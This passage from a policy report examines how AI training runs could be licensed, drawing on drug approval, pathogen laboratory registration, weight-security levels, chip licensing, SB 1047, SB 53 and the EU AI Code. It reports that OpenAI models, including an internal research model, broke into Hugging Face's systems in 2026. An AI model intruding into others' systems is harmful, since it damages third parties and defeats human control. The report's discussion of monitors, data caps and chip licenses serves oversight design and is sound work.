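Such reports usually miss some cases, and the assessment assumed the vaccine was 97 percent effective, which nobody had shown. For trips of up to four weeks, the vaccine came out worse on either figure. Europe's regulator had also reviewed the risks and lifted its own age restriction in July. Valneva says the vaccine is still approved in Europe, Canada, Britain and Brazil.

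Valneva responded to the suspension and waited for an answer. In January 2026, the FDA also put the company's American trial application on clinical hold after another serious case abroad, and Valneva (2026) announced that it was giving up the application and the license. The FDA revoked the license ten days later. FDA's *Biologics License Voluntary Revocation/Release of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitment* (2026) released the company from all nine of its outstanding study obligations, including a randomized trial of whether the vaccine worked and a safety trial with at least 10,000 vaccinated people.

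### What patients gain from early approval

Conditional approval exists because patients can die while waiting for proof that a drug works. Tibau and colleagues cite earlier research finding that accelerated approval made important drugs available about three years earlier than the usual route, and someone with advanced cancer may not live that long. *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, by Friends of Cancer Research, a group that supports the program, examined 344 approvals granted from 1992 to 2024. Companies had converted 54 percent to full approval, and 13 percent had ended in withdrawal. Most of the rest were less than five years old.

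Withdrawing a drug after one failed trial can also be a mistake. The maker of Iressa, a lung cancer drug, took it off the American market after a trial failed to confirm its benefit. Later trials showed that it helped patients whose tumors had a particular mutation, and the FDA approved it again for those patients. Covis cited Iressa in defense of Makena, but the FDA said the cases differed because Iressa's first confirmatory trial had clearly shown an effect in some patients.

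Critics object that full approval does not always mean a drug helps people live longer or better. Of the 102 confirmatory trials that Tibau and colleagues examined, only 34 showed longer survival. Becker's Hospital Review's *Only 43% of fast-tracked cancer drugs show benefits* reports a 2024 study of 46 cancer approvals with more than five years of follow-up. Companies had converted 63 percent to full approval, but only 43 percent had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials. Some patients therefore got effective drugs years early, while others suffered side effects from drugs that did little for them. Early approval is much easier to defend for a fatal cancer than for a travel vaccine.

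### Conditions that come due after training

An AI license that let a developer train first and deliver a safety evaluation later would repeat the weak part of accelerated approval, because the developer would already have the trained model when the evaluation was due. The 2022 reform suggests a better arrangement, in which the regulator could require the developer to have outside testers under contract before the run started, with access to checkpoints and an agreed list of tests. If the developer was slow to arrange this, its run would start later.

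Makena shows that starting a trial early isn't enough if permission continues after a bad result. When the trial failed, the FDA could withdraw approval, but approval did not end automatically. A training license could instead expire on a fixed date unless the regulator had accepted the test results. If it expired, the developer would have to stop the run while it argued its case, which would give it a strong reason to finish the tests quickly. Drug regulators have good reason to avoid automatic expiry, since a slow trial could then deprive patients of a useful medicine. That objection is weaker for an unfinished model because it has no customers.

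Once hospitals and software companies had built the model into their work, they would oppose its withdrawal, much as some patients and doctors defended Makena. Governments can still act fast when determined, as the American government did in June 2026 when its export controls cut off public access to two Anthropic models. But a regulator would face less opposition if it stopped the training run, when the developer would be the main loser.

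Canceling the nine Ixchiq studies exposed few Americans to further risk, because Valneva could no longer sell the vaccine in the United States after giving up its license. Ending an AI developer's obligations when it surrendered a training license would matter more, because the developer would still have the weights and could use them internally. Its duties to test the model and protect it from theft would need to last as long as the weights existed.

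## Security as a condition of starting work: pathogen laboratories and AI computing clusters

American laboratories may not keep anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus or ricin until the government has registered them to do so. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) run the Federal Select Agent Program, which handles registration and enforces rules against theft and accidents. An AI law could similarly forbid a developer to start a training run until its cluster could protect the model's weights from theft.

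A laboratory cannot escape its duties by giving up its registration. It must first prove that it has destroyed its listed agents or transferred them to another registered laboratory, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024. Valneva, by contrast, escaped its study obligations by giving up its vaccine license.

### Registration, background checks and inspection

A certificate of registration covers one location, named agents and specific activities, and lasts at most three years, according to the regulations in the eCFR. A laboratory must get approval before it adds an agent or changes its research. The program approved 960 changes in 2024, and more than half of them altered an existing research plan.

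Applicants list their agents, rooms, staff and planned work, and inspectors visit before the program issues a certificate. Applicants have no right to begin work while they wait, and the wait can last years. Of the 15 new applications under review during 2024, the program approved seven, including one from 2019.

The FBI also checks everyone who could get hold of a listed agent, whether or not they work with it. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. The program barred 18 people that year, most often because they were in the country unlawfully. Four appealed, and all lost.

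These checks search electronic records for evidence such as convictions, so they cannot detect a person's intentions. The FBI's chief suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland (Roll Call, *Army lab fights coronavirus and its own demons*, 2020). Laboratories must now assess the suitability of staff before giving them access to the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, and must keep monitoring those staff afterward.

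Tier 1 laboratories also need at least three physical barriers and an intrusion alarm. Guards or police must be able to reach the first barrier within 15 minutes of an alarm, or the barriers must be strong enough to delay an intruder until they arrive. An inspector can measure the response time and the delay without knowing anything about the research. Laboratories that hold smallpox need a fourth barrier, and staff who work with it unescorted need Top Secret clearances.

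The Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections in 2024, and it reports that it took an average of 19 business days to issue a final report in 2025. A laboratory with serious faults normally has 30 days to correct them, or it can volunteer for a longer plan that the program monitors. The program can suspend a registration if a fault poses an imminent danger to health or to the security of the agents, and it revokes one if the laboratory is unwilling or unable to comply, according to its *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*. A suspended laboratory must immediately stop using the agents and lock them up.

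Suspensions are rare. The Federal Select Agent Program recorded no new ones in 2020, and there were none in 2024. But they can come quickly. USDA's *Suspension of Registration* (2021) notified a laboratory, whose name the agency redacted, of its suspension four weeks after an inspection found failures in security, biosafety, training and records.

### Fort Detrick, 2019

The Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick is the only one in the Defense Department that can safely study viruses requiring maximum containment. Myers (2019) reports in *The CDC shut down an Army lab that's working on an Ebola* that the CDC suspended the laboratory's registration on July 18, 2019, over violations found in June.

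The trouble had begun with the laboratory's wastewater, which a steam plant built in 1953 was supposed to rid of live pathogens before it reached a river. The plant's replacement, which cost more than $30 million, had failed beyond repair in 2016, so the Army kept using the old one. Young's *Did a Military Lab Spill Anthrax Into Public Waterways* reports that the old plant flooded in May 2018. CDC inspectors visited and, as they left, allowed some research to resume. Three days later, an outdoor tank sprayed 2,000 to 3,000 gallons of unsterilized waste onto the ground near a storm drain. The Army said its tests found no pathogens, but it had taken only five swabs, about a week after the spill and after rain.

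The laboratory then switched to treating its wastewater with chemicals, which made work in the containment rooms much more complicated. The CDC found that a researcher had propped open a door that should have stayed sealed while staff moved a large amount of hazardous waste. Supposedly sealed rooms had cracks, and pathogen inventories were incomplete. WFMD's *USAMRIID To Resume Partial Research At Its Labs* adds that staff had not followed local procedures and lacked regular retraining.

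The suspension stopped work on Ebola, plague and tularemia, including a planned test of an Ebola vaccine in monkeys. It also cast doubt on the Army's part in a $22 million project to develop antibody treatments, according to the Frederick News-Post's *Effect of USAMRIID shutdown on research at Fort Detrick unclear*. Research on the new coronavirus continued because that virus was not on the list.

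To restart, the laboratory had to satisfy both the CDC and the Army that it had corrected the faults. The CDC inspected again in November 2019 and allowed a partial restart, with the CDC and Army leaders approving each set of studies separately. After another visit, the CDC restored the full registration on March 27, 2020 (U.S. Army, 2020), 253 days after the suspension began. Roll Call's *Partial safety ban lifted at Army bio lab, lawmakers say* (2020) quotes members of Congress relieved to have the laboratory back during the pandemic.

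The condition was binding, since it closed most of a military laboratory that other parts of the government badly wanted open. Inspection worked less well. The CDC had inspected the steam plant every year without reporting its disrepair, and it did not suspend the laboratory until 14 months after the flood. An employee of the National Cancer Institute, which has a building nearby, noticed the leaking tank. Workers checked twice and saw nothing, and the base acted only when the employee sent photographs the following week.

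Fort Detrick had stopped work once before, solely because of problems in its system for tracking pathogens. The laboratory's commander froze research after the accusations against Ivins, and staff began a full inventory, according to FAS's *USAMRIID Suspends Select Agent Research*. An inventory requirement serves security as well as record-keeping, because a laboratory that doesn't know what it has cannot tell whether anything is missing.

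### Texas A&M, 2007

The suspension at Texas A&M University better shows how a suspension compares with a fine. In February 2006, a laboratory worker there was exposed to *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a serious fever. The university did not tell the CDC until April 2007, after a watchdog group, the Sunshine Project, had asked for its records, according to AVMA's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M* (2007). The CDC stopped the *Brucella* work that month and all work with listed agents on June 30. It found that researchers had studied two bacteria without the required approval. In the laboratories that handled one of them, the Q fever bacterium, 17 percent of staff had raised antibody levels. A CDC spokesman said the agency had never issued such a broad suspension, according to CIDRAP's *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab*.

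In February 2008, nearly eight months into the suspension, the university agreed to pay $1 million, then the largest fine in the program's history. The university's president said she had proposed such a large amount so that work could resume sooner, according to CIDRAP's *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008). The biodefense laboratory accounted for about 1 percent of the university's $570 million in annual research spending, so the fine equaled a little over two months of the laboratory's budget. The university also had a legal reason to settle, because the government could have sought up to $500,000 for each of more than a dozen violations. But it agreed to a record fine partly to end the suspension, which supports the earlier argument that losing time can hurt more than losing money.

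Edward Hammond, who had run the Sunshine Project, thought bad publicity was a stronger deterrent than either. His group learned of the infection through public-records requests, which a private AI company would not have to answer.

### Complaints about cost and lost research

Strict security rules can deter useful research. In a 2010 executive order, reprinted by CustomsMobile, President Obama acknowledged concerns that the cost and complexity of compliance "could discourage research or other legitimate activities". He attributed part of the problem to poor coordination between agencies. The order created the Tier 1 list so that the heaviest security would apply only to the agents most attractive to terrorists.

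The number of registered laboratories has generally fallen since 2015, and 105 gave up their registration from 2015 to 2024. It is hard to tell how many left because of the rules. The three that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents, but the expense of keeping them could also have influenced the decision.

Supporters can point out that, since 2003, the program has reported no deaths among workers and no illness among the public from research with listed agents in registered laboratories. Nobody knows how many thefts or accidents would have happened without the rules. The rules also allow some relief, since the program can suspend part of a registration rather than all of it, and in a public health emergency the government can exempt a laboratory for 30 days and extend the exemption once for another 30.

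### Five levels of security for model weights

RAND, an American research organization, published five security levels for model weights in 2024, each defined by the attackers that a developer's defenses should usually be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the defenses should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
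| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

A state determined to steal a particular model would be a level 5 threat on RAND's scale. RAND's researchers thought that no developer could yet withstand such a threat, and that becoming able to would take years of investment and help from national security agencies. When Anthropic tightened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminals and other non-state attackers. The new standard did not cover states that specifically targeted the company or the most sophisticated insiders, so it was around level 3 at best. Developers may have improved since, although Anthropic delayed a training run in late 2026 partly to work on security.

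Hardware is one obstacle to higher security levels. Nvidia's H100 chip can encrypt the data it exchanges with the rest of its computer, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that protecting a model spread over many chips would probably also require encrypting the fast links between them. Otherwise, someone with access to those links could copy the model's weights in transit. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* reported that Nvidia expected its next generation of chips to support this encryption. A developer that needed it would have had to wait for the new chips, then buy and install them.

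### Why a security condition could delay a training run

A developer has to build or refit a cluster before training on it, so a security condition can delay the start of a run. The regulator can test whether an unapproved employee can access the weights, and it doesn't need to forecast the model's capabilities to do so.

A cap on outgoing data could back up the monitors in the earlier example of technical specifications for a training run. If the compressed weights were again 500 gigabytes and the developer needed 24 hours to notice a theft, a cap of 20 gigabytes an hour would keep the thief from copying all the weights in that time. An inspector could verify the cap by trying to exceed it. The cap would not stop a thief who copied the weights at 1 gigabyte an hour, which would take about three weeks, if nobody noticed.

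How long the condition delayed training would depend on how much warning developers got. If the required security takes L months to build and the law gives N months' notice, the first run waits for

L − N

months, or not at all if N is larger. A law that required level 3 in two years might delay nobody, because developers could include the work in clusters they were already planning. If a law required level 5 in one year and the work took five, it would block every covered run for four years, including harmless ones. Legislators would be under great pressure to grant exemptions long before then.

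Once a cluster passed, the developer could use it for many training runs without further delay. The regulator would then depend on its power to suspend the registration. A suspension as long as Fort Detrick's would be two and a half times the length of a 100-day run.

Theft of weights is also harder to detect than theft of a vial. A laboratory can count its vials, although most apparent losses turn out to be record-keeping errors (eight of the nine that laboratories reported in 2024). Copying a file leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. An AI regulator would have to rely more on monitoring who had access to the weights and how much data left the cluster.

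### How a security condition becomes paperwork

The pathogen regulations require each laboratory to write a security plan. They allow the program to make a certificate depend on an inspection or on "additional information, such as the security plan". In practice the program inspects new applicants. If it lost its inspectors, it could accept plans instead without any change to the regulations, and laboratories could start work without showing that their alarms worked.

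The rules reduce this danger by requiring laboratories to carry out their plans and by setting minimum measures. An AI law could likewise require that no single employee be able to copy the weights, and let the developer choose how to ensure that. If the law required only "appropriate" security, the developer would decide what that meant.

Self-attestation, in which a company certifies its own compliance, is weaker still. Texas A&M was required to report the *Brucella* case but did not do so for over a year. Regular inspections are better but can miss a lot, as the rusting steam plant showed. An AI regulator could do more by hiring hackers to try to steal a dummy file from the cluster and allowing training only after they fail. This would test only the methods those hackers tried, and few people outside intelligence agencies could imitate an attack by a determined state.

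### Chips that need a renewable license

A regulator could also enforce its permission through the time-limited chip licenses mentioned earlier. In the version that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the regulator would issue each chip a small digital file stating how much computing it may do. The process has several steps:

1. The regulator signs the file with a private key, a secret number that nobody else has.
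2. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key, which it keeps in memory that its owner cannot alter. This exposes forgeries.
3. The chip compares the identity number in the file with its own, so the owner cannot use one license on two chips.
4. It also rejects any file whose serial number is not higher than the last one it accepted, so the owner cannot use a license twice.
5. A meter counts the chip's work, for example in ticks of its internal clock. Once the chip has used up its allowance, it shuts down or slows until it receives another license.

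If the regulator withheld the next license, training would stop even if the developer was willing to pay a fine or fight the decision in court. Splitting a run between several sites would do little to avoid this, because every chip would carry its own limit. Intel already uses parts of the idea commercially, selling processors with features that customers unlock by buying a license.

The length of the license would limit how quickly a regulator could stop training. A developer that had just received a month's allowance could train for another month after the regulator decided to stop it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that chips could stop working unless their owners installed a required update at regular intervals, such as every three months. A developer that had just updated its chips could then finish 90 days of a 100-day run before they stopped. Under the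 proposal, authorities could shorten the interval. Weekly renewal would give a regulator much more control, but a fault in the licensing system could then idle every chip in the country within days.

Another drawback of counting clock ticks is that a chip uses them whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. A regulator that tried to stop a training run by refusing a license could also shut down a service that hospitals and businesses relied on, and it might hesitate for that reason. The more ambitious design adds a second processor that monitors the chip's activity and requires a license only for runs above a set size. A sealed enclosure would surround both, and any attempt to open it would erase the secret keys or even destroy the chip.

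Nobody has shown that this would work against a capable opponent. The enclosure might have to resist a government with physical possession of the chip, and the designers accept that early versions may have to compromise on security. O'Gara and colleagues list basic open questions, including what to measure, how to stop owners from bypassing the slowdown, and how to manage licenses for hundreds of thousands of chips. Most chips already in data centers would lack the mechanism, so a developer could train on those until they became too slow to compete. For the next few years, on-site inspections of clusters look like the more realistic way to enforce a license.

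### Secure weights and safe models

Securing a model against theft does not establish that the model is safe for its owner to use or sell. In the pathogen program, even a registered laboratory with perfect security still needs specific approval for certain experiments, such as making a pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors use against it. The program received two requests for such experiments in 2024, both involving botulinum toxin, and approved both.

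A developer with a level 5 cluster could likewise train a model that is very good at attacking computer networks and then offer it to the public. If it planned to publish the weights, as *K2-Horizon* did, the security condition would protect them only until release day. A license would need a separate condition on what the developer may train.

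## California's SB 1047 and the EU Code of Practice: legal duties that reach training

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required AI developers to have security in place before they began training a large model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The European Union's AI Act is in force, and in the accompanying Code of Practice, developers promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Neither the bill nor the EU rules create a license, but a licensing law could borrow duties from both.

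### What SB 1047 required before training

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million, created a new covered model. Before starting to train one, a developer had to meet these duties:

| Duty | Type | What a court would have asked |
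|---|---|---|
| Protect the model from theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by sophisticated attackers | Working capability | Were the protections reasonable, given the risks? |
| Be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly | Working capability | Could the developer actually stop everything? |
| Write a safety and security protocol, including tests for dangerous abilities and conditions for a shutdown | Document | Does it cover everything on the list? |
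| Publish a redacted protocol and send it to the attorney general | Document | Did the developer do so? |
| Carry out the protocol as written, with senior staff in charge | Conduct | Did practice match the document? |
| Take other appropriate measures against unreasonable risks | Conduct | Did the developer take reasonable care? |

The developer would have been the first to judge all six, because no agency had to approve anything. From 2026 it would also have had to hire an auditor every year, who could report a breach but not stop a training run. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations, such as new compute thresholds, but not individual runs. The attorney general would have enforced the bill and could have demanded the full protocol and sued, but training would have gone ahead if the attorney general did nothing.

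The shutdown duty probably would not have delayed a training run. It covered only training and the copies of a model that the developer controlled, not published weights on other people's computers, and a company can already halt a job on its own cluster. Companies that rented out large clusters would also have had to be able to cut off a customer's training.

The security duty was more likely to cause a delay. California laws normally take effect on the January 1 after the governor signs them, so developers would have had about three months' notice. A developer that needed nine months to secure its cluster would have had to wait about six months after the law took effect. But the bill required only "reasonable" protections, and a court judging reasonable care could have considered how a developer's protocol compared with those of its competitors. That comparison would not have been conclusive,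 but a developer whose competitors also had weak security would have had a decent defense.

SB 1047 had less force once training was under way. It banned the use or release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm, but exempted training and testing it. A developer that discovered a dangerous ability during a run could therefore have kept training without violating the ban. It would have had to stop if its protocol listed that ability as a reason for a shutdown, because the bill made the protocol binding. The bill's general duty of reasonable care might also have applied.

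SB 1047's ban would have covered most internal use of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The exemption covered only work on the model itself, so it would not have allowed a developer to use the model to write code for its successor. The ban would therefore have removed most of the model's internal value as well as its sales, weakening the reason to train it.

SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek fines when a violation caused harm or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. A developer whose poor security during training led to none of these outcomes would have risked an injunction instead, which is harder to treat as a business expense. The bill provided for no inspectors, so the attorney general would most likely have learned of a violation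 from an employee, whom the bill protected from retaliation.

### The arguments over SB 1047

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). OpenAI argued that the bill would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California", according to the law firm Linklaters. The Japan Times (2024) reported the industry's warning that companies would leave the state. The bill defined developers by what they trained rather than where they had offices, so a company that moved to Texas might still have been covered. CSIS found that the shutdown duty was among the most controversial provisions and went well beyond anything negotiators had considered for the EU's AI Act.

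Supporters replied that the bill required little that was new. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a fact sheet about an earlier version, pointed out that many frontier developers had already written safety protocols and tested their models' abilities. This answers the complaint about cost well, but it also implies that the bill would have changed few training runs at those companies and would have mattered mainly if one of them later lowered its standards.

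Both sides also argued about how much evidence a legislature needs before it acts. A later analysis by the California State Assembly quotes a warning that early measures may prove useless, but that waiting for proof may leave society unprepared or make the risk impossible to reduce.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the basic functions of large models. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

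The first objection is partly right, since compute is an imperfect guide to ability, but that is a reason to cover more models. The second suits rules about use better than rules about training, because a developer training a model does not yet know every setting in which customers will use it, and a thief who steals the weights can use them in any setting. Mowshowitz, in the newsletter thezvi, did not believe that Newsom really thought the bill was too narrow, and mentioned heavy lobbying as a more likely explanation.

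### What survived in SB 53

California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto of SB 1047. The text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), omits SB 1047's requirements that, before training a model, developers secure it and be able to shut it down. It also omits the ban on using or releasing an unreasonably risky model and the compulsory audits.

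Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must instead publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks. The framework must cover their capability thresholds, safeguards, security for unreleased model weights, and the risks of internal use. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They must also send the office summaries of their assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

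None of these duties directly delays a training run, but the duty to comply with its own framework could indirectly delay a developer's run. If a developer promises in its framework to pause training when a model crosses some threshold, breaking that promise is illegal. But the developer decides whether to make the promise, and it can change the framework later as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer could drop a pause rule on day 60 of a 100-day run and publish the new framework and its justification on day 90.

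SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. Repeated violations could add up, but the law gives the attorney general no power to seek an injunction against training. A false statement about compliance is a separate violation, so a developer that quietly ignored its framework would probably commit two violations.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which the Illinois legislature passed in 2026, follow much the same pattern. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, both raise the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations, and Illinois requires outside audits. Audits make a developer's own pause rule somewhat harder to break, because an auditor might discover that the developer was ignoring it. A draft bill in Congress would override such state laws for three years.

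### The EU Code's promise not to proceed

The AI Act imposes its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model above its 10^25 threshold poses such risk. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the four duties: testing the model for these risks, assessing and reducing them, reporting serious incidents, and keeping the model secure.

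The Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, explains in more detail how to meet them. It is voluntary, but the European Commission (2025) accepts its safety chapter as a way to comply with the Act. The full text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A developer that signs it agrees to the following process:

1. It defines measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.
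2. It explains why its use of these tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and adds a safety margin in case its tests miss something or its safeguards fail.
3. During development it runs quick tests at points it has chosen, such as after a certain amount of compute. Worrying results should lead to a closer assessment.
4. It continues the development, sale or use of the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, it must fix the problem before proceeding.

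The fourth step, Measure 4.2, is the only legal provision discussed here that makes continued development depend on the level of risk. Read literally, it would require a developer to stop a training run if the risk were too high. It could also lead the developer to change the run, since the Code's examples of safeguards include filtering the training data.

The details of the EU Code of Practice weaken its promise not to proceed with development when risks are unacceptable. A developer must complete a full risk assessment before it puts the model on the market, but during training it can rely on quick tests unless they reveal a problem. The responses the Code lists for unacceptable risks are keeping the model off the market, restricting or recalling it, adding safeguards, and assessing the risks again. The list does not include pausing training, although the promise implies it.

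The developer also sets the acceptance criteria, choosing the tiers, the safety margin and the tests, and then decides whether its model has passed. The Code requires the framework to be state of the art, which rules out obviously careless criteria, but two competent developers could still set very different ones.

For security, the developer likewise names the attackers it intends to stop, then adopts the Code's listed protections or equivalents. These apply during training, though the developer can phase them in as the model becomes more capable. A model is exempt if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one, which seems sensible because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

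### What the AI Office can do if it disagrees

The developer must give the framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of confirming it. The developer must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. No deadline depends on the start of training. The developer's full argument that the risks are acceptable is due in a separate report before release, so training may already be finished when the AI Office reads it.

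If the Commission disagrees, it can ask for documents and test the model itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can then request safeguards if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict sales, withdraw the model or recall it. The AI Office may first hold a formal dialogue with the developer, and the Commission can make any commitments the developer offers there legally binding. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

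Restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern the market. A request for safeguards might reach training, for example if the Commission wanted more fine-tuning before it would let sales continue. Using that power on a model still in pre-training would be much harder, because Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, reads this exclusion as covering both pre-training and post-training.

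That reading conflicts with the Code, which calls for risk assessment throughout development. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, treats the Code's early duties as applying to models the Act covers, even before their public release. One way to reconcile the texts is to treat careful development as a condition of selling in Europe. Under that approach, the AI Office could not stop the training run, but it could later bar the model from the EU market if its developer had skipped the assessments.

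This threat matters more the larger Europe's share of the model's revenue. Suppose again that a run costs $500 million and the model would earn $10 billion, a quarter of it in Europe. A developer certain of a European ban would still expect $7.5 billion from elsewhere, so it would go ahead.

### Models that never leave the company

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) reports that a research model available only inside OpenAI had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. The AI Act does not clearly state whether it applies to models available only inside the company that developed them.

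Pistillo's best argument that it does relies on the phrase "putting into service", which includes supplying an AI system for the developer's "own use in the Union". The exception for systems built and used solely for scientific research might not cover a model that also writes a company's commercial software. But if the staff using the model are in San Francisco, that may not count as use "in the Union". Pistillo also considers other arguments, including one based on a provision about AI output used in Europe.

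The Commission's guidance offers another test. Freshfields, a law firm, lists some internal use among the examples of placing a model on the market. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider?* gives two cases. A financial company's internal model counts as placed on the market if it is essential to client services, but not if it only helps staff draft internal reports. A model that helps build the next commercial model falls between these cases. A developer could argue that customers never receive anything from it, and the AI Office could reply that the product would not exist without it.

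### What developers outside the Code owe

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that refusing does not remove the duty to reduce risks, because that duty comes from the Act itself. A developer that does not sign has to show in another way that it meets its duties.

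A developer that has not signed the Code has not promised to halt development when the risks are unacceptable. To make it stop, the AI Office would have to argue that the developer could not adequately reduce the risks any other way, and the developer could object that Article 2(8) excludes development. A signatory would find that objection more awkward to raise because it agreed to the measure, but it could still claim that its own criteria allowed it to continue.

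### Enforcement by the end of 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule on August 2, 2026, although the EU postponed other parts of the Act, including rules for high-risk uses of AI. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff that July. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for a safety unit of 100.

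The Hugging Face attack showed how little the AI Office knew about work inside the companies. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

On August 24, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler regards this as the end of a cooperative period. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that a Commission spokesman said on September 11 that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, and that it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic.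 The steps reported by early December were questions and warnings, and none stopped a training run.

### The same run under each set of rules

Suppose a developer is 60 days into a 100-day run when a checkpoint proves able to break into well-defended computer networks without human help.

Under SB 1047, the developer would have had to stop training if its protocol made that ability a reason for a shutdown, and a judge could have ordered it to follow the protocol. Otherwise it could probably have continued, though it might not have been able to use or sell the finished model. Under SB 53, the developer must follow its framework, but it can rewrite the framework and keep training. As a signatory of the EU Code, it must decide whether the risk is acceptable before it continues. It might conclude that good filters and tight security make the risk acceptable, and the AI Office may not see its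 reasoning until the training run is over.

The maximum fines differ widely. The table assumes the run costs $500 million and the developer's worldwide revenue was $10 billion the year before. It compares each fine with the earlier daily figures of $5 million for hardware and $127 million for revenue.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Equivalent hardware time | Equivalent revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, first violation | $50 million | 10 days | 9 hours |
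| SB 1047, later violation | $150 million | 30 days | 28 hours |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 5 hours | 11 minutes |
| EU AI Act | $300 million | 60 days | 57 hours |

The EU can impose the largest fine, but it would struggle to fine a developer that had honestly applied its own criteria and reached a conclusion that suited it. SB 1047 had smaller fines but firmer duties. A judge could have decided whether a cluster was reasonably secure without accepting the developer's opinion, and could have ordered training to stop. But SB 1047 still left the developer to write the conditions for a shutdown.

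A licensing law could keep the EU's rule against proceeding but have the regulator approve the risk tiers and tests in advance, as at Vogtle. The developer could still run the tests itself, but it could not decide on day 60 that a failing result was acceptable.

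## The 2025 and 2026 bills in Congress: audits, suspension orders and prior approval

No federal law requires American developers to get permission before training or releasing an AI model. Bills before Congress in early December 2026 would add outside audits, orders to suspend dangerous work, and approval before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious ones: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. They differ in how far that power would extend to training.

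### How Congress came to consider emergency powers

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing AI developers in 2023. A framework from Blumenthal's office would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body and maintain programs for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. A developer could have met those terms by running the programs, regardless of the results.

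The idea made little progress until 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a remarkable shift in the policy debate to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its unprecedented hacking abilities. President Trump signed his order on voluntary reviews on June 2. Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a broader law, the Great American AI Act, and argued for it in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

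After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the debate turned to emergency powers. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on July 23 that a new House bill would authorize the government to shut down or restrict risky models. On the same day, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, the successor to their June draft, with three sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

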